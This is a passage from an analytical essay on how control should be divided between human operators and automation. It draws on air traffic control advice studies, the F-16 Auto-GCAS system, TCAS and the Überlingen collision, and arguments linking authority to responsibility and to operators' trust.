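A larger study, *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, tested the idea again with machine learning. Westin, Borst and colleagues recruited 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed the results of 32. Each controller resolved 36 conflicts by hand and returned weeks later to work with a software assistant that gave three kinds of advice. Personal advice imitated the individual controller, group advice imitated the study's controllers as a whole, and optimised advice ignored their preferences and aimed to keep aircraft apart with as little detour as possible.

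Personal advice did not do best everywhere, as it should have if controllers mainly want a machine that works the way they do. Distances in the table are in nautical miles and show how close the optimised advice would let the two aircraft come.

| Simulation | Separation in the optimised advice | Advice that controllers agreed with more |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, conflict A | 6.6 | Optimised, over personal and group |
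| Italy, conflict B | 7.7 | No overall difference |
| Sweden, conflict A | 10.7 | Personal and optimised, over group |
| Sweden, conflict B | 10.5 | Personal and group, over optimised |

One reason may be that the personal advice was a poor imitation. The researchers had too few solutions from each controller to train a model, so they built the personal advice from patterns in six solutions to the same conflict. Most controllers had varied their choices even across those six.

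The distance between the aircraft seems to have mattered more. Controllers differ in how much room they like to leave, and those whose habits were close to the optimised advice mostly responded to it better. The assistant showed either a heading alone, a heading with a diagram, or both with a written explanation that included the intended separation. The fuller versions did not raise acceptance overall, and acceptance tended to be slightly lower with them. Controllers' differing habits help to explain this, since a controller who likes to leave ten miles has a clearer reason to change the advice once she reads that it aims for six.

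Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes an assistant more acceptable, but their results support only the narrower claim that controllers accept advice more readily when it leaves the separation they would have chosen. A controller can accept or reject a particular piece of advice without changing her general trust in the software. If an assistant took less control after every rejection, it would do so even when the controller still trusted it and only disagreed about four miles of separation.

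In their earlier paper, Westin and colleagues point out that controllers might not trust a new system until they have used it, or use it until they trust it. They suggest starting with advice that matches the controller's own style and moving gradually towards better solutions as she gains trust. Like Saeidi and Wang's algorithm for robots, this approach starts from the operator's present preference and then improves on it. An obvious drawback is that the software will at first reproduce the controller's mistakes.

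### A machine that takes the decision

Fighter pilots have a system with much more authority than Bekier's controllers would accept in automation. When a fighter is about to hit the ground, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control from the pilot and pulls the aircraft up without first requesting the pilot's approval.

Niedober, Ho and colleagues describe how the software works in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*. The software locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain, projects its path, and compares that path with the shape of the ground ahead. If the aircraft is going to hit the ground, the software waits until the last moment, flies the recovery, and returns control to the pilot as soon as the danger is over.

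The system is designed to prevent a common cause of pilot deaths, crashing an undamaged aircraft into the ground. A pilot can lose consciousness from the forces of a hard turn, or feel level in cloud or darkness while diving upside down. According to *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the US Air Force and NASA, these crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

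Development began in 1984, but the system entered service only in late 2014. Pilots were part of the difficulty. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides from an Australian society of air safety investigators, describes their "fierce resistance" even though lives were at stake. The developers responded by studying the pilots' objections.

### The ranked rules and the nuisance budget

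Auto-GCAS follows three design rules in order of priority, which Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, set out:

1. Do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft.
2. Do not impede the pilot's mission.
3. Avoid collision with the ground.

The system's purpose, rescuing pilots, ranks last among its rules. When the rules conflict, letting a pilot carry on takes priority over ensuring every rescue, because a pilot who has had several unnecessary pull-ups may switch the system off.

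To follow the second rule, the developers had to know when a pilot would consider a recovery premature. They found out in flight by having pilots head towards terrain under different conditions and pull up at their own comfort threshold. The pilots then rated their anxiety, so that the researchers could tell whether a pilot had pulled up sooner or later than intended.

Earlier work had defined a nuisance by height above the ground, but the new tests used time, counting back from the last moment at which the aircraft could still clear the ground with a hard recovery. Pilots considered a recovery a nuisance if it began more than 1.5 seconds before that moment. The developers call this interval the nuisance budget. It is the same for all aircraft because the calculation of the last moment already accounts for how sharply each one can climb.

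The figure of 1.5 seconds is also why the machine flies the recovery itself instead of warning the pilot. Niedober and colleagues report that even an alert pilot needs at least two seconds to react to a warning and begin a proper recovery. A warning therefore has to sound at least two seconds before the last moment, but pilots consider a warning that early a nuisance. If it sounds within 1.5 seconds of the last moment, the pilot can't react in time. A computer can, because it needs no reaction time.

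Pilots switched off earlier warning systems because of nuisance alarms, and the rate of these crashes had not changed by the mid-2000s despite the many warning systems in use. The machine took more control, so it could wait longer and interrupt less. This is the opposite of what one might expect from the argument from disuse, since a warning leaves the pilot in control and so seems more acceptable.

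The 1.5 seconds also have to cover possible errors in the machine's map, its estimate of its position, and its prediction of the recovery. If these errors could add up to one second, the software can start the recovery a second early and stay within the limit. If they could add up to two, it must either start early enough to annoy pilots or fail to prevent some crashes. Better maps and navigation therefore made the system more acceptable to pilots as well as more accurate.

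### The manoeuvre, the cue and the switch

When Auto-GCAS takes over, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. Pilots train to do the same, and the test pilots told Lyons and colleagues that this familiarity helped them trust it. The controllers in Italy and Sweden also preferred advice that resembled their own practice. But a pilot about to hit the ground has far fewer good options than a controller choosing headings for two aircraft, so designers can match pilots' habits with a single manoeuvre.

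Pilots can also see an intervention coming. Two arrowheads on the head-up display, which shows flight information in the pilot's line of sight, move together and meet as the aircraft approaches the point where the system would act. Lyons and colleagues worry that this cue could encourage overtrust. Pilots could use the arrowheads to see exactly how much room is left and fly lower than before, but the system was designed on the assumption that they would fly as they did without it.

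The system starts a recovery without first getting the pilot's approval, but the pilot can override the recovery and can switch the system on or off during operations.

### What the pilots told interviewers

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California, for 20 minutes to an hour each, about a collision-avoidance system. Its designers aimed to prevent about 98% of the collisions it targets. Its ability to avoid false alarms contributed most to the pilots' trust. They also mentioned its reliability, which they had seen in tests.

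In a survey from the same research programme, pilots chose which of ten levels of automation they would be comfortable with in Auto-GCAS. At level 1 the human does the whole job, and at level 10 the computer decides everything, including whether to tell the human. According to Niedober and colleagues, 65% of the pilots chose level 7, at which the computer does the whole job and then has to tell the human what it did. The human no longer makes the decision at that level, so the line that Bekier found does not hold everywhere. Controllers were considering the part of the job they enjoy most, whereas Auto-GCAS takes over only after the pilot has let the time for a comfortable recovery pass.

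Test pilots are not typical users, because they had long experience of the system and considerable training on it. Niedober and colleagues warned before it entered service that other pilots might still resist it. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, therefore interviewed operational F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study. They report that pilots generally received the system well and trusted it appropriately. Pilots kept a "healthy skepticism", tended to blame faults on the hardware, and gained trust from news of lives saved. The researchers were surprised that pilots did not think an activation harmed a pilot's reputation. They also found that the display cue could change how pilots fly, as Lyons and colleagues had feared.

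These interviews cannot show how often pilots switch Auto-GCAS off. A pilot may praise the system to a researcher and still disable it for a low-level exercise. Measuring this would require recording the position of the switch over many flights, much as the IIHS observers did with parked cars. The interviews also cannot establish that pilots' trust was appropriate, since that depends on how they fly when the system is on and how reliable it is in those conditions.

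The interviews are also poor evidence about causes. Every pilot met the late intervention, the familiar manoeuvre and the display cue as parts of one system, so a pilot who credits the cue cannot know that he would have rejected the system without it. Bekier's controllers asked for ease of use, but ease of use then did little to predict acceptance in an experiment. Nobody checked whether pilots who trusted Auto-GCAS more were more likely to leave it on. The interviews make it very plausible that false alarms would have ruined the system, but they give no figure for trust to compare with Bekier's 4% to 7%.

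### The count of lives saved

NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2 December 2026) gives the latest count, from Tal Galaor, head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, who credited Auto GCAS with saving at least 13 airmen and 12 F-16s. Israel's F-16s will soon get the system. The US Navy is also about to install it on two types of carrier aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

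That count covers only F-16s and comes from the manufacturer. In April 2022, The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) already listed 12 F-16s saved, along with three F-22s. So either the system has saved no more F-16s since then or Galaor used an old figure.

People also disagree about what counts as a save. The Air Force counted all three F-22s, while Lockheed Martin was sure of only one. In one of the disputed cases, over the Gulf of Mexico in 2016, the pilot heard the system's warning and recovered before the system took control. The warning helped, but a recovery like this is not evidence that the machine should take over.

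Even on the lower count, the system has saved a dozen aircraft that would probably have crashed. That count is weak evidence of acceptance, though, because it includes only flights with the system switched on. We would also need to know how many aircraft hit the ground after a pilot switched it off.

### Acceptance in advance and trust at the moment

The F-22 rescue that both sides accept took place in Alaska in June 2020. The pilot was flying in cloud and concentrating on a display when he banked the aircraft to 135 degrees, which left it upside down with its nose dropping. The system took over at 13,520 feet, with the aircraft flying at about 600 miles per hour. The recovery ended about 2,600 feet above the ground.

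Suppose a trust-based rule had been used to decide who controlled this aircraft. A pilot who doesn't know he is upside down has no reason to think he needs help, so he may be as sure of himself as he was a minute earlier. If his confidence in his own flying is 0.9 and his trust in the system is 0.8, a rule that compares the two would leave him in control. He would fly into the ground even though his trust in the system was high.

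A pilot's failure to intervene is not always a sign of trust. Lockheed Martin describes a student from the Arizona Air National Guard who passed out in a high-speed manoeuvre and came round while Auto-GCAS was rolling the wings level. While unconscious, he had no view on whether the machine should fly. Software that inferred trust from how rarely a pilot intervenes might have rated his trust very highly and given the machine control. That would have been the right result, but based on a mistaken estimate of his trust.

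The Air Force also has the Pilot-Activated Recovery System, which leaves the decision to the pilot. A pilot who notices that he is disoriented presses a button, and the computer returns the aircraft to a safe attitude. As The Aviationist explains, this does not help pilots who don't notice their disorientation or cannot reach the button. Auto-GCAS covers those cases because it needs no decision from the pilot at the time.

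Auto-GCAS depends only on pilots accepting it in advance, when they have time to think about the decision. Test pilots set the 1.5-second limit using their own comfort thresholds, and operational pilots decide whether to fly with the system on. A trust-based rule instead responds to trust in the moment, which is the pilot's willingness to depend on the machine during the dive itself.

The argument from disuse is partly right about this case. The developers had to limit the machine's control to what pilots would tolerate, and pilots might have switched off a system that intervened three seconds early. But the developers set one fixed limit for all pilots. The argument should therefore conclude that a machine should take no more control than operators will accept beforehand, rather than no more than its operator trusts it with. Designers can establish that limit without estimating anyone's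 trust during use.

The switch does let pilots allocate control according to their trust, as a defender of trust-based allocation could point out. A pilot who has had two pointless pull-ups in a week can turn the system off before the next flight, and turn it on again after hearing that it saved a colleague. Trust therefore still affects whether the system is in use. But the pilot makes this choice himself, knows that he has made it, and can make it on the ground, none of which is true when software estimates his trust and shifts control during a dive.

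Acceptance by people other than pilots also counted. In 2003 the US Secretary of Defense told the armed services to cut accidents by half, and an analysis a few years later concluded that fighters could meet the target only with Auto-GCAS. According to Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighter units, Mapes, who wrote the analysis, estimated a saving of $65 in aircraft for every dollar spent. A pilot who joins a squadron today finds the system already installed. Leaving it on would count as endorsement only if he has thought about it and agrees, not if he leaves it on because everyone else does.

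Acceptance in advance also works best where people already agree on what the machine should do. No pilot wants to hit the ground, and nearly all would recover in the same way. Air traffic control is harder because, as Westin and colleagues note, it can lack an agreed standard for the best solution. Controllers can all agree that two aircraft must stay apart and still disagree about which one should turn.

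## The argument that authority should match responsibility

If two air traffic controllers disagree about which aircraft should turn, software cannot follow both of them, so someone must have the final say. An obvious candidate is the person who will have to explain what happened if the aircraft come too close. The argument from responsibility generalises this thought:

1. People will hold the operator to account for the outcome.
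2. It is unfair to hold someone to account for what they had no authority to prevent.
3. So the operator should have final authority over the machine.
4. So control should follow the operator's trust.

Unlike the argument from disuse, this argument would apply even if operators never switched off machines they distrust. Suppose the inspection robot breaks a gas pipe while driving itself, and the engineer who supervises it has to account for the damage. If she couldn't have stopped the robot, she can complain of unfair treatment, even though it drives through corridors better than she does.

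### Responsibility without authority

David Woods, an engineer who studies how people work with complex systems, and his colleagues describe the operator's position in their 1994 book *Behind Human Error*. They use the term "responsibility-authority double bind" for cases where people answer for an outcome but lack the authority to take the actions they consider necessary. One example is a diagnostic program that prompts an operator for data and then presents its solution. Even if the designers call this solution advice, the operator can be wrong in three ways. She may reject a correct solution, follow an inadequate one, or rightly suspect the solution but fail to find a better one herself.

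She was free to reject the program's answer in each case, so she had formal authority. But the program solved the problem and left her to type in readings, which gave her little basis for her own judgment. In the view of Woods and his colleagues, she therefore lacked effective authority.

People can face the same problem without a computer. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, managers at another plant made staff follow every written procedure exactly, although the procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradictory. Workers were at fault if they broke a procedure or if they followed one that proved inadequate, and the authorities could fine them personally for errors. They coped by quietly "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said". Woods and his colleagues add that separating responsibility from authority seems to make organisations worse at handling surprises,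 although they say the evidence is limited. If they are right, safety as well as fairness is a reason to keep the two together.

Charles Billings, a NASA researcher, based a design philosophy for airliners on the same idea. In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991), he assumes that the pilot bears ultimate responsibility for the safety of the flight and concludes that the pilot must be in command. To be in command, the pilot must have an active role, know what is going on and be able to monitor the automation, which must behave predictably enough for the pilot to notice when it fails. A pilot who may overrule the autopilot but cannot tell what it is doing does not meet these conditions.

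Billings also gives a reason that does not depend on responsibility, which is that people can cope with failures no designer foresaw, such as the engine failure that crippled a DC-10 near Sioux City in 1989. Billings was writing in 1991, and this reason weakens as computers get better at handling new situations. The argument from responsibility does not weaken in the same way, because a pilot who is held responsible for a crash has the same complaint however capable the autopilot is.

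### Blame for failures of the whole system

The best-known support for the first premise is *Moral Crumple Zones*, by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the reputation of the technology.

At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level, so the operators judged it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. A blocked pipe had led to the accident. That pipe had caused trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen to keep the reactor running, but in early headlines the press blamed human error.

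Elish's second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. One of them pulled the nose up, which made the aircraft stall, and they never recovered control. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors on this model.

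Both cases support the first premise, but the Air France crash is awkward for step 3. The pilots had final authority throughout those last four minutes, but they lacked practice in manual flying and a clear picture of what was happening. Their authority therefore did little to make the blame fair. It may have made unfair blame easier, since anyone could point out that the pilots were flying the aircraft. A trust-based rule could put operators in the same position. An operator's trust often falls because the machine has started to fail, and the rule would then give her control at the worst moment, with a record showing that she was in charge.

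In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault but that the safety driver might face charges. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged the company. Police believed the driver had been streaming a television show, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But Uber had given her a job that people do badly, watching a machine that almost never needs help and stepping in within seconds when it does.

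Elish also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed the technician that it had delivered no dose. Lawsuits and newspapers blamed the manufacturer and its software. The technician could not have known about the fault, and investigators had spent months on it before the story became public. The first premise is therefore only a tendency. It seems most reliable where the operator could see that something was wrong and could act, so giving operators more authority may also bring them more blame.

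An experiment on mock jurors suggests another reason why people near a machine get blamed. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 Americans divided the fault for accidents involving generative AI, such as a loss of data, between the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the system itself. About a third of them gave the system some of the blame. The researchers then told them that the system was not a legal person and could not bear fault. When the jurors divided the blame again, the system's share often moved to the victim and the user, so a company does not necessarily take on the blame that its software cannot bear.

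### How the prospect of blame changes reliance

A defender of step 3 might hope that people who expect to answer for the outcome will use their authority well. Some evidence supports this. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people could get advice from an AI that was usually wrong. When paid for accuracy, participants asked for advice less often, overrode it more and answered more accurately. The researchers compare this to Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's 2000 finding that people follow bad automated advice less when someone holds them accountable for accuracy.

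But people can also rely on a machine too little when they worry about how others see them. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants sorted images over 50 rounds with the help of AI recommendations and then had a video call with a member of the research team. Participants with heightened image concerns relied on the AI significantly less and performed worse, although their pay depended only on accuracy. Relying less on the AI hurt their performance when its advice was good, but helped when the advice was bad.

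In medicine, the threat of a lawsuit seems to favour following the machine. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked people to judge a fictional doctor whose cancer patient had come to harm after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the recommendation. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. Arranging the average ratings of the 1,202 American laypeople by the dose that the patient received shows what the machine's support was worth:

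| Dose the doctor gave | The AI had recommended this dose | The AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The same treatment scored 0.42 points higher when the doctor had the AI's support. The effect was less consistent in Germany, where the 248 physicians judged a nonstandard dose clearly more reasonable if the AI had recommended it, but laypeople did so only for the standard dose. Participants were judging a doctor in a story, so the results are not evidence of how real doctors behave. But they show that a doctor who wants to stay out of court has a reason to accept a recommendation she distrusts.

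Bail judges may respond to a similar incentive. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) compared cases with and without an algorithm's recommendation to the judge. Lenient recommendations raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Unlike a prediction, a recommendation tells the judge what to do with each risk group, such as setting money bail for one but not another, as the Minneapolis Fed explains in an article on this research. Albright's results fit the idea that this protects judges, who can point to the recommendation if someone they release commits a crime.

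Public scrutiny can make people more likely to follow a machine's recommendation. According to *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, just before a vote, judges up for re-election become much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant. Their decisions return to normal soon afterwards, and the rate of misconduct before trial hardly changes. But in interviews for *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025), one participant described judges who avoid AI because a wrong decision could hurt them in a later election.

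Fear of blame therefore pushes people towards whichever choice is easier to defend, and which choice that is varies between workplaces. This is a problem for step 4 in particular, because it makes an operator's behaviour a poor sign of her trust. She may leave a machine in control because overruling it would look bad, or take over from a machine she trusts because using it would look lazy.

### The cost of leaving the decision to the driver

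Even if accountable operators would use their authority perfectly, they might not have time to use it. The engineers Toshiyuki Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan examined this problem in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (2012), using a simple model of a car whose driver may fail to brake. They asked whether the car's computer should only warn the driver or apply the brakes itself.

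The traffic situation is either unsafe (U), for example because the car ahead has braked hard, or safe (S). The driver is either taking action (A) or taking no action (NA). The computer can be wrong about both, so its classifications are in quotation marks. "U" means that the computer has classified the situation as unsafe. The computer checks the traffic first. If the result is "U", it checks the driver, and it warns the driver or brakes only if that result is "NA".

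The driver most needs help in the state (U, NA), where there is a hazard and she is not responding. Three probabilities then matter:

- P("U"|U) is the probability that the computer detects the hazard.
- P("NA"|NA) is the probability that it detects the driver's inaction.
- P(IA|warning) is the probability that the driver initiates the right action after a warning.

If the computer's two checks fail independently of each other, the chance of preventing an accident is

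with a warning: P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(IA|warning)

with automatic braking: P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA)

Warnings and automatic braking both require the computer to detect the hazard and the driver's inaction, but a warning also requires the driver to respond in time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the computer detects 95% of hazards and 98% of cases of inaction, and that the driver heeds 70% of warnings. Warnings then prevent 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.70, or about 65%, of the accidents, while automatic braking prevents 0.95 × 0.98, or about 93%. Leaving the decision to the driver therefore results in about 28 more accidents in every 100 such emergencies. Warnings would prevent as many accidents as automatic braking only if the driver heeded all of them.

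The computer will also intervene when it should not. If the situation is safe and the driver is rightly doing nothing, the probability of inappropriate support is

P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA)

for a warning and for automatic braking alike, because the computer makes the same mistake in both. If it mistakes 1% of safe situations for hazards, it intervenes inappropriately in 0.98% of them. The consequences differ, though. A false warning annoys the driver and may lower her trust, whereas sudden braking on a clear road could cause the car behind to hit her.

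Because safe situations are common, this difference could reverse the result. Suppose there are 10,000 safe situations for every emergency. For each emergency, automatic braking would then prevent 0.28 more accidents than a warning, but the computer would also brake by mistake about 98 times. If more than about one in 350 of those mistakes led to an equally serious crash, the warning would be safer overall. If the computer mistook only 0.1% of safe situations for hazards, automatic braking would remain safer unless more than one in 35 mistakes led to such a crash. Machine authority is therefore easiest to defend for systems that rarely act by mistake.

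Inagaki and Sheridan point out that a designer can reduce these mistakes by having the computer wait and collect more information. As with Auto-GCAS, waiting hurts warnings more than it hurts automatic action. The model may also overestimate the benefit of warnings, because it treats the driver's response rate as fixed, but drivers who hear many false alarms may stop responding. If the rate in the example fell from 70% to 40%, warnings would prevent only 37% of the accidents.

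The model counts accidents, so it does not directly answer an argument about fairness. But it shows that the second premise doesn't lead to step 3 in an emergency. Blame is unfair when the person could not have prevented the outcome, and a driver with one second left may be unable to prevent it whether or not she has the final say. Inagaki and Sheridan likewise warn against blaming operators who had full authority but too little time.

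### Hard and soft protection

Drivers also cause accidents by doing the wrong thing, such as changing lanes into the path of a faster car. In the second half of the model, the computer infers from the driver's mirror glances that she is about to change lanes, then checks whether the next lane is clear. If it isn't, the computer can warn her or resist the manoeuvre. Under hard protection, her steering has no effect for a while, and she cannot override this. Under soft protection, the steering wheel becomes stiffer, but she can still change lanes by turning it harder.

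| Support | When it prevents a collision | What a mistake costs the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The computer is right and the driver heeds the warning | Annoyance |
| Soft protection | The computer is right and the driver gives up the manoeuvre | Extra effort at the wheel |
| Hard protection | The computer is right | The chance to make a safe lane change |

All three give inappropriate support equally often when the lane is safe, because they depend on the same two checks. Hard protection prevents the most collisions, but drivers in a simulator did not fully accept it, though they did accept automatic braking. The simulated computer never made an error in these experiments, so false interventions cannot explain the resistance. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but dislike one that stops them from doing what they want.

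Soft protection keeps a version of step 3. The machine acts first and the driver can overrule it, so she has the final say without having to notice the danger before the machine does. But she can also overrule a correct intervention.

The same choice arises in traffic law. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires that a driver "shall in all circumstances have his vehicle under control". Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour*, considers automatic intervention not fully compatible with this rule. A later amendment allows systems that the driver can override or switch off, and systems that meet international technical standards.

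Inagaki also describes a worry among Japanese regulators that drivers would stop paying attention if cars handled every emergency. Manufacturers in Japan therefore limited automatic braking to making a collision less severe. Inagaki doubts that drivers would rely on emergency braking that way. It takes over for only a few seconds, too short a time for drivers to gain anything by attending to something else, and they would be risking their lives.

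### The collision over Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided at night near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which Inagaki (2005) describes in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*. Each system exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft to find their position and altitude. If two aircraft are on course to come too close, their systems coordinate to instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend, 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. Pilots should respond within five seconds, and they have to carry out the manoeuvre themselves because TCAS does not fly the aircraft.

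Over Überlingen, TCAS instructed one crew to descend, and they did. It instructed the other crew to climb, but an air traffic controller, unaware of the TCAS instructions, had told them to descend. They followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided.

International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS when its instruction conflicts with a controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. For those few seconds, the controller loses authority over the aircraft he is supposed to keep apart. The rule is only a limited argument against human authority, however, because a pilot still flies the manoeuvre and may refuse a dangerous one.

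The collision raises a difficulty for step 4 that the car examples do not. TCAS works only if both crews comply, because instructions that are safe together can be deadly when only one crew obeys. If control in each aircraft depended on its own pilots' trust, a crew that distrusted TCAS would endanger everyone in the other aircraft too. Those people have a strong claim not to be exposed to this risk, and the fact that the distrustful pilot would answer for the crash does little to weaken it.

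### Moving responsibility along with authority

Under the rules on TCAS, once a pilot leaves the assigned course to follow TCAS, the controller is also no longer responsible for separating that aircraft from others that the manoeuvre affects. The rules relieve him of responsibility, though they could have tried to make his position fair by giving him more authority.

This suggests a general reply to the argument. The first two premises show that responsibility and authority should go together, but not whether to give authority to the person responsible or responsibility to whoever has authority. If a manufacturer's software makes the decision, the manufacturer can be held responsible for it. If an engineer's employer orders her to let the robot drive, the employer can be held responsible for the broken pipe.

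Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 transfers responsibility along with control. While an authorised self-driving feature is in use, the person in the driving seat commits no offence through the way the car drives. The company behind the feature answers to a regulator for how it drives. The person must still respond to a request to take over, which is within their control, and loses the protection if they fail to do so in time.

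Transferring responsibility is harder than changing a statute, because newspapers, colleagues and juries also assign blame. The mock jurors moved blame from the software to users and victims without being told to. Elish sees another obstacle in how autopilots are certified. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the records show human error and no fault in the machine. A transfer of responsibility would also have to cover the handover, including whether a person could realistically have managed it.

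It could also make operators less careful. People who earned money for accuracy checked the machine's advice more, so an engineer who will never have to explain a collision might watch the robot less closely. This is a good reason to leave her responsible for what she can influence, such as where she sends the robot and whether she reports its faults, but it does not justify blaming her for a collision she could not have stopped.

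Step 3 therefore holds only conditionally. If the law or an employer still holds the operator accountable for a decision, she should have authority over it, and the time and information to use that authority. Her control over an outcome is a matter of degree, so authority and responsibility can also be shared.

Operators can also exercise authority in advance. Inagaki proposes that automation may act in an emergency without an order if the operator approved such life-saving actions beforehand. He also considers engine failure during take-off, when the pilot must continue above a certain speed because too little runway remains to stop. He concludes that the pilot should decide whether to stop while the aircraft is well below that speed, but that the computer should have authority just below it if the pilot might hesitate. The time left determines who is in control here, and the pilot can know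 and accept this arrangement before the flight.

### From final authority to trust

Even if step 3 were true without conditions, step 4 would not follow, because an operator can have final authority over a machine that takes no account of her trust. A switch and a reliable override would give her that authority. She could use them to keep control of a robot she trusts, perhaps because she wants the practice, or to give control to one she distrusts because she has two others to steer.

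A trust-based rule can even take authority away from the engineer. Suppose the robot's software estimates her trust at 0.62, just above a threshold of 0.6, so it takes over the driving and then hits the gas pipe. She did not choose to let it drive and may not have noticed that it had started. If her employer holds her to account because "she trusted it", she is back in the double bind that the argument was meant to free her from.

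The engineer would have more authority if she set the threshold herself, saw every change of control and could reverse it. She could then reasonably answer for adopting the rule, much as a manager answers for a task she has delegated. But that authority would come from her decision to adopt the rule, and she would answer in the same way if she had chosen one based on the robot's collision record.

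A defender could reply that the software only predicts what she would decide if there were time to ask her. Constantly asking her permission would be impractical, and acting on a good prediction might follow her wishes more closely than relying on a switch she is too busy to reach. This reply is the most promising way to get from step 3 to step 4, but it works only if a machine's estimate of her trust can substitute for her own judgment.

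## Whether a machine's estimate of trust counts as the operator's judgment

In reply, the defender treats an estimate of the operator's trust as a forecast of what she would decide, but even a good forecast of a decision is not the decision itself. An assistant may know her manager well enough to be sure he would approve an order for new chairs, yet if she signs his name on the form, he still hasn't approved it. But if he has already told her to sign for anything under £500 that she thinks he would want, her signature carries his authority, even when she guesses wrong.

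### The button, the glance and the decision to wait

Suppose the inspection robot is driving down a corridor and the engineer presses a button to take over. She may distrust the robot, or she may have seen a crack she wants to look at. The software doesn't need to identify her reason, because pressing the button is enough to give her control.

Now suppose she presses nothing but starts looking at the robot's camera picture more often. The software treats frequent checking as a sign of distrust, so its estimate of her trust drops from 0.65 to 0.55. Because this is below the threshold of 0.6, the software hands her the controls. She was actually checking the picture to look at the crack, and she is holding a cup of tea. The designer who chose the threshold and assumed that frequent checking means distrust influenced this handover more than she did.

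Better sensors might prevent that mistake, but they would not help when the estimate is already accurate. Suppose the engineer distrusts the robot after a software update and expects it to scrape a wall, but decides to let it continue because she wants to see how the update performs and nothing in this corridor is fragile. The software correctly estimates her trust at 0.3 and gives her control, which is the opposite of what she decided.

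The operator considered her trust along with the value of the test and how little harm a scrape would do. Respecting her judgment therefore does not imply following her trust, however well a machine measures it. A designer could add the other considerations to the model, but it would then be a model of her decisions, and she would still have to authorize the machine to act on the model's forecasts.

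### One glance, two opposite handovers

A driving experiment shows how much the designer contributes to a handover that nobody requested. Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018), in *Adaptive automation*, had 31 people steer a simulated car at 70 km/h and change a CD six times. An eye tracker detected when they looked away from the road. In the backup condition, the software took over the steering once a driver had looked away for 1.5 seconds. In the forced condition, the software was already steering, and it handed the steering to the driver after the same 1.5 seconds. Cabrall and colleagues point out that carmakers commonly return control to drivers who stop paying attention, though this design may seem perverse.

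The same glance gave the machine control in one condition and took it away in the other. The designers chose between these outcomes when they wrote the rule, and the drivers did not make that choice by looking at a CD player.

Nevertheless, 22 drivers preferred the backup, while eight preferred to steer throughout and one preferred the forced version. The backup also kept drivers closer to the middle of the lane, with a median worst deviation of 1.67 metres, compared with 2.49 metres when they steered throughout. An unrequested handover can therefore be both useful and welcome. But three drivers said they would rather switch control themselves, and some experienced handovers when they had no CD to change. The researchers could not tell whether the eye tracker had failed or the drivers had looked away to test the system.

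The eye tracker detected distraction, which is easier to infer from a glance than trust is. A driver who looks away may trust the car, or she may have forgotten about it. Drivers also looked away more when they had the backup, so handing over control itself affects where they look. If software took looking away as a sign of trust, it would keep control, the driver would feel free to look away for longer, and the estimate of her trust would rise again.

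*Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation* (Vogl, 2026) describes the same problem for signals from the body. A change in a pilot's heart rate or gaze may come from workload, stress, fatigue, surprise or a sensor fault. Even if software identifies the cause correctly, it needs separate evidence that intervening would help. Vogl also holds that a forecast of danger does not by itself give the machine authority to act.

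### Adaptable and adaptive automation

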